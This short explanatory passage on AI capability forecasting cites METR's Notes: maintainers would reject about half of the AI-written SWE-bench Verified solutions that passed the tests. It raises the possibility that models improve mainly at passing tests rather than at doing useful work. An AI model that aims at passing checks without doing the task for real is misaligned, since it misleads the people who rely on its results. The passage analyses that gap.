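High benchmark scores may also overstate how much useful work models can do. According to METR's *Notes*, researchers found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If that share stays the same, faster progress on benchmarks still brings useful AI closer. If models improve mainly at passing tests, the gap between scores and useful work will grow, and forecasts extrapolated from scores will be too early.
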